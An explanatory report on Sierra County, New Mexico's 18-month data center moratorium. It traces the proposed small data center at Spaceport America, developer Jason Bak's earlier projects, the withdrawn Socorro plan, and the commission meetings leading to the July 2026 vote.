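# Sierra County, New Mexico's 18-Month Data Center Moratorium

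## What is a data center moratorium, and who governs land in Sierra County?

On July 21, 2026, the three commissioners of Sierra County, a rural county in southern New Mexico, voted unanimously for an 18-month moratorium on data centers. The measure is Resolution 2026-51, the Sierra County Commission's *Resolution Opposing Development of Large-Scale Data Centers Within Sierra County* (2026). Residents had been fighting a Canadian company's plan for a data center and solar array at Spaceport America, a state-run launch site in the county, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico county adopts data center moratorium as residents protest Spaceport proposal* (2026). New Mexico holds the site's land in trust to earn money for schools and other public institutions, so the state would be the project's landlord.

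### Data centers, megawatts and cooling

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including for AI. Developers and regulators usually measure its size by the electrical power it draws, in megawatts, rather than by floor area. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a megawatt-hour is the energy used in one hour at one megawatt. A 10-megawatt center running at full power for a day therefore uses 240 megawatt-hours.

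Santa Fe County (2026), when announcing its own moratorium, equated one megawatt with the electricity use of roughly 1,000 homes. At that rate, 12 megawatts would be more than enough for every home in Sierra County, even if each of its roughly 11,400 residents lived alone. A hyperscale data center, the largest kind, draws about 100 to several thousand megawatts.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, and the computers fail if the heat stays in the building. Many centers remove it by evaporating water, which works well in dry air but uses up the water. Closed-loop cooling recirculates the same liquid, so little evaporates, but chilling the liquid can take more electricity. The choice of cooling therefore matters a great deal in a desert county, and one center's water use is not a reliable estimate for a center with a different design.

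For a sense of the upper range, KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026) describes a complex proposed in California's Imperial County that could consume more power than the entire county used in 2024. It is projected to use around 750,000 gallons of water a day, or about 840 acre-feet a year. An acre-foot, the usual unit for water in western states, is enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.

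### Moratoria, resolutions and ordinances

A moratorium is a temporary halt on approving a kind of development, and governments mostly use it to give themselves more time. Santa Fe County stopped issuing development permits for data centers for 18 months while staff write rules on water, energy and noise, according to KANW's *Santa Fe County becomes latest New Mexico community to adopt data center* (2026). No developer had a proposal pending there. Larimer County, Colorado, halted the process at an earlier stage by no longer accepting or processing land-use applications for new data centers.

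Moratoria vary widely in length. Imperial County's supervisors froze approvals for 45 days. Larimer County's commissioners adopted their pause in January 2026 and have extended it twice, most recently to February 2027. *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, by the law firm WilmerHale, treats such pauses as a step toward lasting rules. They had become common by the time Sierra County acted. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 local data center moratoria across the United States in a tally released eight days after the Sierra County vote, according to S&P Global.

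A government that wants a moratorium also has to decide how large a data center must be for the pause to apply. Santa Fe County first proposed a threshold of 100 megawatts, which would have exempted almost any data center smaller than hyperscale, and then cut it to one megawatt. Montgomery County, Maryland, set the threshold at 25 megawatts, and a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 set it at 20.

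Whatever the threshold, a moratorium works by withholding approval, so it has force only where the government that adopts it has the power to approve projects. This is why land ownership matters so much in Sierra County.

The legal form also matters because a resolution states a governing body's position or decision, while an ordinance is a local law, adopted with set notice and publication, that can bind private parties. The Sierra County Commission's *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that commissioners used both at one meeting in April 2025. They passed an ordinance that limits what landowners may do by restricting open burning in the unincorporated parts of the county. They also passed a resolution, which imposed no requirements on landowners, in support of neighboring Catron County's disaster declaration.

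Counties use resolutions for housekeeping such as paying bills, but some have also used them to impose moratoriums. Sierra County did so, and Larimer County adopted its halt on applications by resolution under Colorado law. Santa Fe County used an ordinance for its moratorium.

### The county and its commission

Sierra County is large and sparsely populated. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Resident Population in Sierra County, NM* (2026) puts the population at 11,395 in July 2025, down slightly from 11,527 in 2021. The county covers 4,181 square miles and has 2.8 people per square mile, according to the figures in Census Reporter's *Sierra County, NM*.

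The county's population is also unusually old. In 2024, 39.2 percent of residents were 65 or over, compared with 20.3 percent in New Mexico and 18 percent nationally, according to USAFacts' *How many people live in ?*. SimpleMaps' *Sierra County NM United States*, which republishes census survey data, gives a median household income of $41,600 and a labor force participation rate of 37.4 percent. Retirement presumably explains much of that low rate. In Resolution 2026-51, the county commissioners list retirement communities as part of the local economy, along with agriculture, ranching, tourism, outdoor recreation and natural resource development.

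Several of those trades depend on water. Truth or Consequences, which the *Sierra County, New Mexico* entry lists as the county seat and largest city, has a hot springs district. At the July hearing, former mayor Steve Green warned that the aquifer beneath it was in danger, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Sierra County commissioners unanimously endorse 18-month moratorium to thwart data center*. Elephant Butte, a smaller city nearby, shares its name with a reservoir on the Rio Grande. The county government was concerned about water well before the data center vote. In March 2025, the commissioners passed a resolution asking for a conservation pool, or reserved volume of water, at the reservoir, according to that month's Sierra County Commission *Regular Meeting Minutes* (2025).

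The Sierra County Commission's *Regular Meeting* (2026) minutes for February list the three members of the Board of County Commissioners as chairman James Paxon, vice-chairman Hank Hopkins and Sandy Jones. State law gives counties broad power to protect the safety, health and prosperity of their inhabitants, and the commissioners invoked it in July. That power is geographically limited. Cities have their own governments, which is why the burning ordinance covered only unincorporated areas, and state trust land is managed from Santa Fe.

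### Who holds what at Spaceport America

The State Land Office manages that land. The commissioner of public lands, or land commissioner, heads the office and is elected statewide. Stephanie Garcia Richard was commissioner in 2026. The New Mexico Administrative Code's *Definitions* (2023) lists the land under the Spaceport as 18,461.45 acres. That is about 29 square miles, or 0.7 percent of the county.

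The State Land Office leases this land to the New Mexico Spaceport Authority, the state agency that runs the site. The first lease took effect in January 2007, and a new 40-year lease followed in March 2025. The new lease allows the Authority to grant and renew long-term subleases, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Spaceport America welcomes Japanese startup as new tenant*. A company that builds at the Spaceport therefore usually subleases the land from the Authority.

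That second step needs the land commissioner's approval. The New Mexico Spaceport Authority's *Spaceport America Lease Agreement* (2018), an older contract with a rocket company, shows how the approval works. Before the contract could take effect, the Authority had to get the commissioner's consent to both the lease and the company's planned uses, including anything it wanted to install. The contract predates the 2025 lease, but the commissioner still rules on subleases. In September 2026, Garcia Richard refused the sublease the data center developer wanted, as Bowling reported in *New Mexico land commissioner shoots down Canadian data center company's pitch* (2026).

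On paper, control of the land passes from the State Land Office to the Authority to the tenant, and the county surrounds the site. Whether the county's moratorium applies inside the site is disputed, but the county is more involved there than the formal arrangement suggests.

The governor appoints six of the Spaceport Authority's board members with the state senate's consent. One of them must live in Sierra County, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Spaceport authority created; membership*. County residents also help pay for the spaceport through a 0.25 percent gross receipts tax, New Mexico's counterpart to a sales tax. Doña Ana County, to the south, levies the tax too. A separate six-member board receives and distributes the excess revenue. Spaceport America's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists two of the three commissioners who voted for the moratorium on that board, Paxon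 as vice-chair and Hopkins as a member.

Road access to the launch site evidently involves more than one owner. In June 2026 the commissioners approved a road closure that the Authority had requested for July, according to the minutes of the Sierra County Commission's *Regular Meeting* (2026). At the same meeting they discussed Spaceport Road, or County Road A013, and Paxon wanted to bring together the State Land Office, the state transportation department and private landowners to address it. A year earlier the commissioners had voted on transferring the road to the transportation department and, a month after that, on recognizing it as a public easement.

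The county may be a party to the lease. Ex Terra's *New Tenent Announced at Spaceport America* reports that the Authority and Sierra County signed the 2025 lease with the State Land Office. But in the same announcement the Authority's executive director, Scott McLaughlin, called it a lease "between our two agencies", and the annual report's account of the signing mentions only the Authority and the State Land Office. The commissioners listed "State Land Office/Spaceport Lease" on the agendas of closed sessions in March and April 2025, when Paxon and Hopkins were members and Jones was not, but the minutes of both meetings record no vote on it. If the county did sign the lease, it could point to a contract as well as its general powers.

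Federal agencies also have some control over flight. The Authority operates under a launch site license from the Federal Aviation Administration, the *Commercial Space Transportation License*. An agreement with the Army's neighboring White Sands Missile Range gives the Spaceport's customers access to restricted airspace.

### What the Spaceport does, and for whom

Spaceport America is an airfield and rocket range in the Jornada del Muerto, a desert basin outside Truth or Consequences. Its runway is 12,000 feet long, and the land around it has room for more hangars, according to a status presentation by Spaceport America. Rockets launch from a separate vertical launch area, and a third separate area houses experimental technology. The rockets fly only suborbital paths, up and back down, because safety rules confine orbital launches to the coasts.

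The anchor tenant is Virgin Galactic, the space tourism company founded by Richard Branson. It flew from New Mexico ten times between May 2021 and June 2024 and has since been building a new class of spaceship in Arizona. In September 2026, McLaughlin told a legislative committee that the company expected to resume commercial flights in early 2027 (*Spaceport America Status*, 2026). Other companies use the site mainly for tests that need empty land and controlled airspace. The table draws on the annual report, the Albuquerque Journal and McLaughlin.

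| Company | What it does at the Spaceport |
|---|---|
| Virgin Galactic | Flies paying passengers and research payloads to space; rents the Gateway to Space building |
| UP Aerospace | Launches suborbital research rockets; first flew from the site in 2006 |
| SpinLaunch | Tests a giant centrifuge that flings payloads upward; ten test flights since 2021 |
| HAPSMobile and AeroVironment | Develop high-altitude unmanned aircraft |
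| Swift Engineering | Flies a long-endurance unmanned aircraft, which reached 67,000 feet in July 2025 |
| Hermeus | Tests uncrewed high-speed aircraft from a hangar it built itself |
| Sirius Technologies | Took a two-year lease in 2025 to test a reusable rocket |

Most of the Spaceport work goes to people outside Sierra County. A New Mexico State University study, which the Authority commissioned and summarizes in the annual report, estimates that Spaceport activity accounted for 56 direct jobs in Sierra County and 256 in Doña Ana County in 2024.

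Virgin Galactic's long gap between flights has also cost the Authority money. The company still pays about $3 million a year for its building, but since September 2024 it has paid a minimum user fee of $50,000 a month instead of the usual $188,889. The Authority received $3.75 million from the company in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, down from $6.01 million two years earlier. About 25 other companies paid a total of $2.10 million, more than four times what the Authority earned from such customers in 2019. McLaughlin asked legislators for another $975,000 to cover a shortfall. The five-year plan he showed them calls for more customers that don't need airspace, such as companies that test electromagnetic effects.

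## What was proposed at Spaceport America, and by whom?

The Spaceport Authority had been discussing a data center, another potential customer that doesn't need airspace, since 2021. Its spokesman, Charles Hurley, confirmed the talks in June 2026, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Defeat of Socorro data center has some worrying about relocation*. He said a developer wanted 50 acres of the Spaceport near Engle for a "testing and demonstration facility" for high-performance computing. It would run mainly on its own solar panels, and its cooling system would need filling only once. Fifty acres is less than 0.3 percent of the state trust land under the Spaceport.

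The developer was Jason Bak, a Canadian entrepreneur who lives in Vancouver. New Mexicans know him mainly as chief executive of Green Data, which also uses the names Green Data Centers and Green Data Center Real Estate Inc. In *A Canadian developer’s New Mexico data center pitch may be dying*, an investigation for the news outlet Source NM, Bowling (2026) reports that Bak initiated the talks with the Spaceport while two of his projects in Illinois were faltering. According to Bowling, Bak represented Aetherion, another of his companies, in those talks, but officials and reporters have mostly used the name Green Data for that project too.

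### Jason Bak's record

Bak does not dispute that he has never built a data center. He has a degree in applied physics from Simon Fraser University in Canada and has led two renewable energy companies, Finavera Renewables and later Solar Alliance. In 2016 Will Stephens, the mayor of Murphysboro, Illinois, read a press release about Solar Alliance's plans for a solar project and a program for unemployed coal workers. The town of about 7,000 was losing coal jobs and needed new employers, so Stephens asked the company to consider investing there.

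Bak planned to overhaul a packaging factory that had closed in the early 2000s. The plan evolved into a solar-powered cryptocurrency mine, where computers would earn digital currency by performing calculations. The actor William Shatner endorsed the project in 2018, but Bak's company NuYen never built the mine. During the pandemic, the old factory was briefly the headquarters of One Touch Medical, which Bak had formed to deliver masks and COVID-19 tests to Canada.

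In 2021 Stephens learned from a newspaper that Bak was bidding for part of a former Motorola campus in Harvard, another Illinois town, and wanted to put a solar-powered data center there. The deal had fallen through by 2022, and the Murphysboro project ended in 2023. Stephens told Bowling that the record he could see was "all style and no substance."

Bak disputes the verdict but not the facts. He said that the utility in Murphysboro couldn't supply enough power and that problems with the building's foundation had changed the project's economics. He compared a developer's portfolio to planted seeds, only some of which grow, and said he had developed successful wind farms in Ireland and British Columbia. Bowling relies on Bak's word for the wind farms and doesn't give their names or sizes. If they did as well as he says, they are real evidence that he can develop power projects, a large part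 of what he was offering New Mexico, but much weaker evidence that he can build and run a data center.

Bowling (2026) reports in *Attendees commandeer New Mexico Tech town hall* that, after a public meeting in May 2026, Bak said Elon Musk had no experience building rockets either. Bak added that other Green Data executives had built numerous data centers across the country and that he had designed one himself that was never built. The article doesn't name the executives or their projects, so the claim about them is hard to check.

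The two failures in Illinois prove less than Stephens implied, because a developer can have good reasons to abandon a site. The bigger problem was how Bak described his experience. In March 2026 he told the trustees of an electric cooperative in Socorro, New Mexico, that his company had been "developing data centers" for six years, and listeners could easily have assumed that it had built some. Joe Gonzales, who chairs the Socorro County commission, later called the company "too green" and unproven.

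### The 10,000-acre plan in Socorro

Bak says that Spaceport officials introduced him in 2024 to the leaders of New Mexico Tech, a state university in Socorro. A Spaceport spokesperson told Bowling that Bak had asked for the introduction.

Bak and the university's leaders signed a letter of intent in January 2026, according to documents later released under the state's public records law. On March 6, the university's Board of Regents heard about a "potential Green Data Center opportunity" during the interim president's update and discussed infrastructure and water use. At the end of the meeting, under announcements and new business, the chairman asked the administration to keep evaluating the proposal, and the board voted unanimously to give the administration authority in the matter, according to New Mexico Tech's *Board of Regents Minutes* (2026).

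The public found out the same month, when Bak spoke to the electric cooperative. He wanted to build the world's largest "renewable-led" data center beside a huge solar array and draw most of its water from the air. He also mentioned nuclear power. *Green Data Socorro*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the plan at two gigawatts, well into the hyperscale range. According to the entry, Green Data would supply the power infrastructure and leave the computing to tenants.

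The whole development would have covered 10,000 acres (nearly 16 square miles), 200 times the area under discussion at the Spaceport. The Sierra County Citizen's June article mistakenly gives the size as 10,000 square feet, which is less than a quarter of an acre.

Bak told Bowling that a factory making solar panels for the site could employ as many as 580 people. In June he told Socorro County's commissioners that the data center would bring $50 million a year in local economic impact at full operation, according to *New Mexico county adopts yearlong data center moratorium* (Bowling, 2026). Neither article gives a basis for the figures.

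New Mexico Tech was interested because it needed revenue. According to Paterson's *The Battle of Socorro*, Michael Jackson, who became the university's permanent president in May, said legislators were telling universities to be more self-sufficient and had failed to close a $7 million funding gap that a study had found.

Residents worried most about water. They also feared electronic interference with the Very Large Array, a radio observatory about 50 miles west of Socorro, and one former resident warned that construction could stir up depleted uranium left by the university's tests. Some looked into Bak, and KRWG (2026), a public broadcaster, described a Facebook page called Concerned Socorro that carried background on his unbuilt projects. KRWG calls Stephens the mayor of Hillsboro, but he is the mayor of Murphysboro.

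The university's handling of the plan drew as much criticism as the plan itself. The alumni association called it a "secret, sole source project process" that followed no public contracting procedure in the state. According to New Mexico Tech's *Board of Regents Minutes* (2026), speakers at the April meeting questioned the project's feasibility and the developer's credibility, and chairman David Lepre replied that the board was still gathering information and had decided nothing. The board had not approved a data center, but six weeks earlier it had voted to let the administration go ahead with its evaluation. Most of the audience probably did not know about that vote.

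Opposition grew stronger in May. The nearby village of Magdalena passed a resolution against the project, and by June 1 an online petition had 4,644 signatures. The county had 16,595 residents at the 2020 census, though people outside it could have signed. About 200 people attended a university town hall on May 19, where they heckled Jackson and the Green Data executives and stopped the company from showing its presentation on the screen. Bak was conciliatory, telling a man whose sign read "big data big lie" that he wasn't wrong and blaming the industry for dealing badly with communities.

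Jackson had planned a slow review. His slides, New Mexico Tech's *Data Center Town Hall* (2026), listed further public meetings through September, checks by outside experts and, if the project still looked viable, work toward a land lease. After the meeting he told Bowling he still wanted to inspect Bak's atmospheric water generator before judging the idea.

Socorro County was by then considering a one-year moratorium, but it might not have stopped the project. A university spokesperson said New Mexico Tech believed that, as a state-owned institution, it was exempt from local zoning and building ordinances on its own property, according to Government Technology's *Locals Concerned About New Mexico Tech's Proposed Data Center*. Sierra County would soon face a similar question about the Spaceport.

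The university withdrew two weeks after the town hall. In a June 2 statement on New Mexico Tech's page *Proposed Data Center Information* (2026), Jackson wrote that the project would benefit from roughly 16 square miles in a single block, and that the university held less than half of what the project would need. He added that a proper evaluation would take a great deal of time and require an independent third party. He and Bak had agreed not to renew the letter of intent.

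The lack of land was reason enough to stop a plan of that size. Oddly, though, the university announced the shortfall about five months after signing the letter, when it could have checked its own holdings before signing. The hostility at the town hall presumably made it easier to withdraw.

Jackson left room for a new proposal. He said it would help most if a similarly designed facility had already been running for some time, so that the university could judge the idea on real data. The small demonstration center that Bak had been discussing at the Spaceport since 2021 might have met that condition. If Bak still hoped to build in Socorro, he now had another reason to get the smaller project built.

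In March, Bak told the cooperative that his company would leave if the community said no (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico county officials approve process to consider data center moratorium*). On June 9, at the meeting where Socorro County adopted its moratorium, he argued that Green Data was trying to avoid demands on local infrastructure but that residents were treating it like every other data center developer.

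### Attention returns to the Spaceport

Some Sierra County residents suspected that Bak would now turn to the Spaceport. They raised this with the county commissioners on June 23, and chairman James Paxon denied that anyone had made such a proposal. Commissioner Sandy Jones told the Sierra County Citizen afterwards that he had heard talk of a data center at the Spaceport. He thought it could cause trouble for White Sands Missile Range, whose operations are restricted. Two days after the meeting, Hurley confirmed the five years of talks.

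Paxon may not have known about them. He also chairs the board that distributes the spaceport tax revenue, and in January Scott McLaughlin, the Authority's director, briefed that board on current and new customers. The minutes, included in the June meeting packet (Spaceport America Regional Spaceport District, 2026), list five companies, but not Green Data or Aetherion. In June the Authority asked the board for about $7.4 million for projects such as a larger aircraft apron and better water monitoring, none of them a data center. This is weak evidence, because the customer list was partial and a developer without a lease might not have counted as a customer.

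In another statement on July 21, the day of the moratorium vote, Hurley said the Spaceport had not signed a lease, construction agreement or development agreement with Green Data and was not in talks with any other data center developer, according to Bowling. The Authority itself may have been interested in more than a single demonstration site. The Sierra County Citizen wrote in its report on the vote that the Authority had looked at building a small data center "and possibly more."

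### The August 19 meeting

Four weeks after the vote, Bak and James Prendamano, the founder and chief executive of PreReal Investments, met local officials to discuss a small data center at or near the Spaceport. The meeting was closed and unannounced, according to the Sierra County Citizen's *Proposal for new data center back on the drawing board*. The officials in the room included Truth or Consequences mayor Rolf Hechler and city manager Gary Whitehead, as well as Elephant Butte mayor Richard Holcomb. Paxon joined by phone.

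Paxon said that the state's open-meetings rules did not apply. He reasoned that none of the three governing bodies had a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to do business, because no other member of the county commission or of either city's governing body took part. If the Citizen's account of who attended is correct, the county commission did lack a quorum, since Paxon was one of its three commissioners. But the lack of a quorum didn't prevent the officials from announcing the meeting or letting residents in.

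The published account of what they discussed rests on poor evidence. Holcomb recorded the meeting and used a program to produce a transcript and a summary. Project Consequences, the residents' group that campaigns against data centers in the county, obtained both. The transcript is full of errors and doesn't name the speakers, so the Citizen's reporter, Tom Sharpe, inferred who some of them were from the subjects and names mentioned. His article has also had errors. It originally gave the power use as 5,000 megawatts, which he corrected to five after a reader objected, and it dates the county's moratorium to July 14 instead of July 21.

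The first speaker, presumably Bak, described two buildings, each of about 11,000 square feet and using about five megawatts of power. They would have closed-loop cooling and take water from the air, and he said the Spaceport could use any spare water. He said the project would be less than one or two percent of the size of Project Jupiter, the $165 billion data center campus in Doña Ana County. Another speaker said that Green Data had an Australian partner, which hoped to open a factory in Santa Teresa, near Project Jupiter, to make the devices that collect the water.

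This looks very much like the proposal Hurley had described in June, though the Citizen presents it as new. The Citizen estimates that each building would need 20 to 25 acres of solar panels. Two buildings would therefore need 40 to 50 acres, which is about the size of the site near Engle. Both descriptions include a cooling system that needs only one fill, though a speaker in August mentioned occasional topping up. Neither description identifies who would use the computers, or for what.

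Much of the conversation was about politics. One speaker, presumably Prendamano, complained that the Spaceport had spent five years "working with these guys," which was far too slow for a business, and argued that decisions about state land should have nothing to do with Sierra County. Participants wondered how the November election might affect the county's willingness to accept a data center. They leaned toward working with state senator Crystal Diamond Brantley rather than state representative Rebecca Dow, because Dow was facing re-election and had to be careful.

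Another speaker blamed the opposition on an internationally funded disinformation campaign and suggested using public records requests to find out who was behind it. The article reports no evidence for the accusation. The transcript doesn't identify the speaker, so the remark cannot fairly be attributed to Bak or any particular official.

### The proposed Aetherion sublease

Aetherion's name came up two weeks later, when land commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard turned the project down. Her September 3 letter referred to "the proposed Aetherion sublease."

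Her wording and Hurley's July statement can both be true, because he had ruled out signed agreements and a proposed sublease is unsigned. He had also referred only to Green Data, so his statement, read literally, didn't cover Aetherion. In June, however, he had said, without naming a company, that no lease with the developer was final. Most likely, Bak and the Authority were still negotiating and had signed no lease under either name.

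It is unclear how far they got. No letter of intent between the Authority and Bak has come to light, nor have any Authority board minutes discussing the project. The slides McLaughlin showed legislators on the day of Garcia Richard's letter also contain no reference to a data center. This doesn't rule out a preliminary agreement, since the Socorro letter was two months old before the public heard of the project.

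McLaughlin told Bowling that he would abide by the letter but was open to working with Bak once any moratoria applying to the site expired. He said any future discussions "will be up to Aetherion and Jason Bak." Bak did not respond to Bowling's request for comment, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that he had tried again.

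## How did the commissioners come to vote for a moratorium?

Data centers were not on the agenda when the Sierra County commissioners met on June 23, so four residents raised them during public comment. In the minutes, the clerk covered the subject in three short sentences and called the data center a rumor. Four weeks later, the same three commissioners voted unanimously for a moratorium.

### The June 23 meeting

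Sulome Anderson of Monticello told the commissioners that data centers bring light and noise pollution and need large amounts of electricity and water. June Russett conceded that the talk about the Spaceport might be only a rumor, but said residents wanted to act early. Brielle Feltous also spoke against the idea. Kyle Smith made the most specific request, a moratorium, according to the Sierra County Citizen.

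In an interview afterwards, Smith said that data centers could use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use, to acquire and demolish homes. That concern had little relevance to the Spaceport, where the state already owned the land.

The audience applauded the speakers, and chairman James Paxon objected. "If you continue that," he said, "I will ask the sheriff to escort you out." Smith replied that the applause was meant as support for a ban, not disrespect. Paxon denied that anyone had proposed a data center and said he would be open with the public if he heard of a plan for one. Hank Hopkins and Sandy Jones said nothing on the subject.

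Jones had not contradicted Paxon in public, but he said more by telephone after the meeting. He told the Citizen about the talk he had heard and his worry about White Sands Missile Range, and said that the Spaceport "barely has enough water to do their own operations." So at least one commissioner doubted the project before the Spaceport had confirmed that it existed.

The Spaceport Authority apparently had a representative at the meeting too. The attendance list includes the person the Authority names as its contact on a road-closure application in the July meeting packet, the Sierra County Commission's *Agenda* (2026). The commissioners approved a road closure for the Authority that morning, which would have been an easy time to ask it about a data center, but the minutes don't mention anyone doing so. The representative may have known nothing about one.

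Two days later Charles Hurley, the Spaceport's spokesman, confirmed that the residents were right about the talks. The residents now had a new complaint, that a state agency had been discussing the project since 2021 without telling them.

### Project Consequences and the draft resolution

Bowling reported that by the July vote, residents were calling their campaign Project Consequences. The name presumably combines Truth or Consequences with Project Jupiter, the much larger data center campus to the south. Published reports don't include the group's founders, founding date, or size. It seems to have grown out of the small group that spoke in June. Bowling quotes Anderson soon after introducing the campaign but doesn't describe her role in it.

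The Sierra County Citizen describes Project Consequences as opposing new data centers in general, not just the one at the Spaceport. How the campaign began is less clear. Smith's request on June 23 is the earliest reported call for a moratorium in the county, but no report identifies him as a member of the group.

Residents could point to examples elsewhere in the state. Socorro County had adopted a one-year moratorium on June 9, as Bowling reported. On June 30, a week after the four residents spoke in Sierra County, Santa Fe County adopted its own, which it had lengthened from 12 months to 18 in response to public comment. On July 9, twelve days before the Sierra County vote, state representative Micaela Lara Cadena, a Democrat from Mesilla, went on the radio station KSFR to discuss a planned statewide moratorium bill, the subject of Davis (2026), *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium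 bill for 2027 legislative session*.

Meanwhile, someone had put data centers on the commission's July agenda, but neither the agenda nor the press coverage identifies who. Agenda items are due by the Monday of the week before a meeting, according to Sierra County's *Meeting Agendas, Minutes, Packets*. If the county followed that rule, the item was submitted by July 13, less than three weeks after Paxon's denial.

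The Sierra County Commission included a full draft of the item, a "Resolution Opposing Development of Large-Scale Data Centers Within Sierra County," in the meeting packet. In the draft, the commissioners acknowledged that they had "become aware of a proposal" for one or more large-scale data centers at or associated with the Spaceport. The draft was very different from Paxon's position in June.

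The draft's arguments also concerned the water and power used by hyperscale centers, which are much larger than the 50-acre demonstration facility Hurley had described. The commissioners may have heard about a larger plan. More likely, whoever wrote the draft relied on general arguments against the industry, which are mostly about very large data centers.

The draft would have done little more than put the county's opposition on record. It praised the Spaceport at some length and declared "firm opposition" to large-scale data centers. County staff would have sent copies to the governor, the Spaceport Authority, the State Land Office, three other state offices and the county's legislators, with a request to consider the effects on water, farming and the power supply. The draft did not include a moratorium or a plan to study one.

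### The July 21 meeting

The commissioners took up the draft at their regular meeting on July 21. The agenda and the signed resolution both give that date, and the county's list of agendas shows no meeting on July 14, the date the Citizen later gave for the vote.

More than 60 people came to the meeting, the commission's largest audience in recent memory, and about half spoke against data centers, according to the Sierra County Citizen. The newspaper calls the session a hearing, but the agenda lists only ordinary public comment, limited to three minutes per speaker. Thirty speakers at three minutes each would have taken an hour and a half, about half of the roughly three-hour meeting. The commissioners also had other business, including the county's annual budget and more road closures for the Spaceport.

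Speakers repeatedly raised concerns about water. Several said the low levels of the Rio Grande and Elephant Butte Reservoir proved the county had no water to spare, and others pointed to falling groundwater.

The other main complaint was secrecy. Suzanne Carlstedt said she had supported Spaceport America but felt "a sense of betrayal" on learning that it had been negotiating with the company since 2021. She no longer trusted it to protect the water that supplied homes, farms and the hot springs from being bargained away. Her complaint about the timing was well founded, since Hurley himself had given the year. She had less evidence that the Spaceport would give up local water, because Hurley had described a cooling system that needed filling only once. But residents had only the Spaceport's word for that, and they had just lost much of their trust in it.

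Alice Hutchins of Truth or Consequences accused the developer, Jason Bak, of "stonewalling, misinformation and blatant lies." As her example, she said that he had not responded when state representative Rebecca Dow asked him about water, energy and the economic impact. That example, if accurate, would support the charge of stonewalling but not the charge of lying.

Dow, a Republican, was up for re-election in November, and her Democratic opponent, David Mooney, was also in the room. Mooney said he had watched Project Jupiter up close and believed that developers came to New Mexico because they thought they could take advantage of its people. He offered to work with Dow if she would join the fight against data centers. His offer, made in front of the largest crowd the commission had drawn in years, and Dow's questions to Bak suggest that neither candidate saw much to gain from defending the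 project.

Connie Brown said the Spaceport had come with promises of huge financial benefits, but that county taxpayers were still helping to pay for it. She also compared data centers with the spread of deserts in China, which she blamed on overgrazing, land clearing and industrial development. That comparison has little bearing on data centers. The Spaceport was a better example because everyone in the room had lived with the result.

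Dawz Cochran, a farmer, had come mainly to ask for help protecting his land from flooding. He called the AI plans ridiculous and wanted the county to put its money into tourism and small businesses.

Monica Miller asked whether everyone in the county would vote on the decision or whether the commissioners had already made up their minds. After five years of talks, she said, it sounded like "almost a done deal," and the choice should not belong to "a handful of folks that have got money on their minds." The Citizen reports no reply from the commissioners. The three of them did not call a public vote, and they decided on the moratorium themselves by the end of the meeting. Hurley said in a statement that day that no lease had been signed.

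### The case against a moratorium

Only a few people spoke in favor of data centers. One was Joan Baker, who works for the construction union Local 412 and lives in Los Lunas, a town south of Albuquerque where Meta runs a data center. She said she had formed a nonprofit to train "disengaged youth" from Sierra and three other counties for construction work. "Once I come into town and I train them," she asked, "where will they work?" Her answer was Santa Teresa, El Paso or Pecos, Texas, places where companies were building data centers. She accused the opposition of hype and misinformation and asked the commissioners to postpone the resolution.

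Baker had a professional interest in construction, but her point about young people leaving was serious in a county where nearly two in five residents are 65 or over. It was a weaker argument for this particular project, because a small demonstration center might employ a construction crew for a while but would not give young people the steady succession of building jobs she described.

Nate Stephens, a developer in Truth or Consequences (not the Illinois mayor who dealt with Bak), wanted the commissioners to reject a moratorium and form a resources task force. He thought a new kind of industry could develop around the Las Palomas gap, using its minerals, geothermal energy and deep brackish water. He called a moratorium "a pause" rather than a strategy, and said the county should understand its opportunities before accepting or rejecting them.

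His opponents could have accepted most of this. A county can study its resources during a moratorium, and the final resolution gives time for study as the reason for the pause. The two sides disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. A developer might win approval before the task force finished its work, but a moratorium might lose the county investors who would not wait 18 months. Stephens's stronger point was that the county should not decide before it had the facts. In the resolution they later passed, the commissioners called for studies of data centers but also declared firm opposition to them.

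The commissioners were still willing to hear from Stephens afterwards. The Sierra County Commission's *Agenda* (2026) for August 18 lists him as the presenter of "A Vision for Sierra County."

### From letter to moratorium

Jones argued for going further than the draft letter. According to Bowling, he cited several Democratic lawmakers' push for a statewide moratorium and said he was fairly convinced that the legislature would seriously consider the issue. He said a county moratorium "carries a bit more weight than just a letter to six people" who would soon be out of office. The draft names six state offices, and the first official listed, Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham, was due to leave at the end of the year.

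Jones wanted to influence legislators by showing them that Sierra County was concerned before they took up a bill of their own, and an 18-month moratorium would last well beyond the 2027 session. He was right that a new governor might ignore a letter addressed to the old one, but the draft would also have gone to the county's own legislators, who were on the mailing list. The commissioners kept the instruction to send copies and added the moratorium to it.

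Six weeks earlier, at a special meeting on June 9, Jones had voted against an emergency fireworks ban that county officials could lift if it rained. He called the ban "strictly unenforceable" and said the county had never enforced it, according to the minutes in the July packet. But in July he justified the moratorium largely by the message it would send, a reason that would hold even if the county had trouble enforcing it.

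The two main reports differ on who proposed the moratorium. Bowling writes that Jones proposed amending the resolution into a moratorium. The Sierra County Citizen reports that Hopkins first moved to study a moratorium and then, after hearing from the public, moved to adopt one.

Both could be right about the moratorium if Jones suggested it and Hopkins made the formal motion. Hopkins usually makes the motions, including 13 of the 17 recorded in the June 23 minutes. The moratorium meeting was streamed on YouTube, and the commissioners were due to consider its minutes for approval on August 18. Either record should show who made the motion.

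The packet supports Bowling's description of the first draft as a resolution that would have sent letters to state leaders. Hopkins may have suggested a study aloud, or the Citizen may have confused the draft with the final version, which does call for studies.

Stephens had come ready to argue against a moratorium, which suggests that some people in the room knew one was possible. Residents had been asking for one since June, and two other counties had already acted. But the vote would have surprised anyone who had read only the agenda. *Sierra County enacts 18-month data center moratorium in surprise vote* (D'Ammassa, 2026) described the outcome as unexpected, and Bowling also called the amendment a surprise.

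It is unclear how much the crowd influenced the vote. The Citizen's order of events suggests that the speakers persuaded Hopkins to go further, but neither report gives his reasons or Paxon's. Jones's public argument was about the legislature. No report explains why the moratorium is 18 months long, though Santa Fe County had chosen the same length three weeks earlier.

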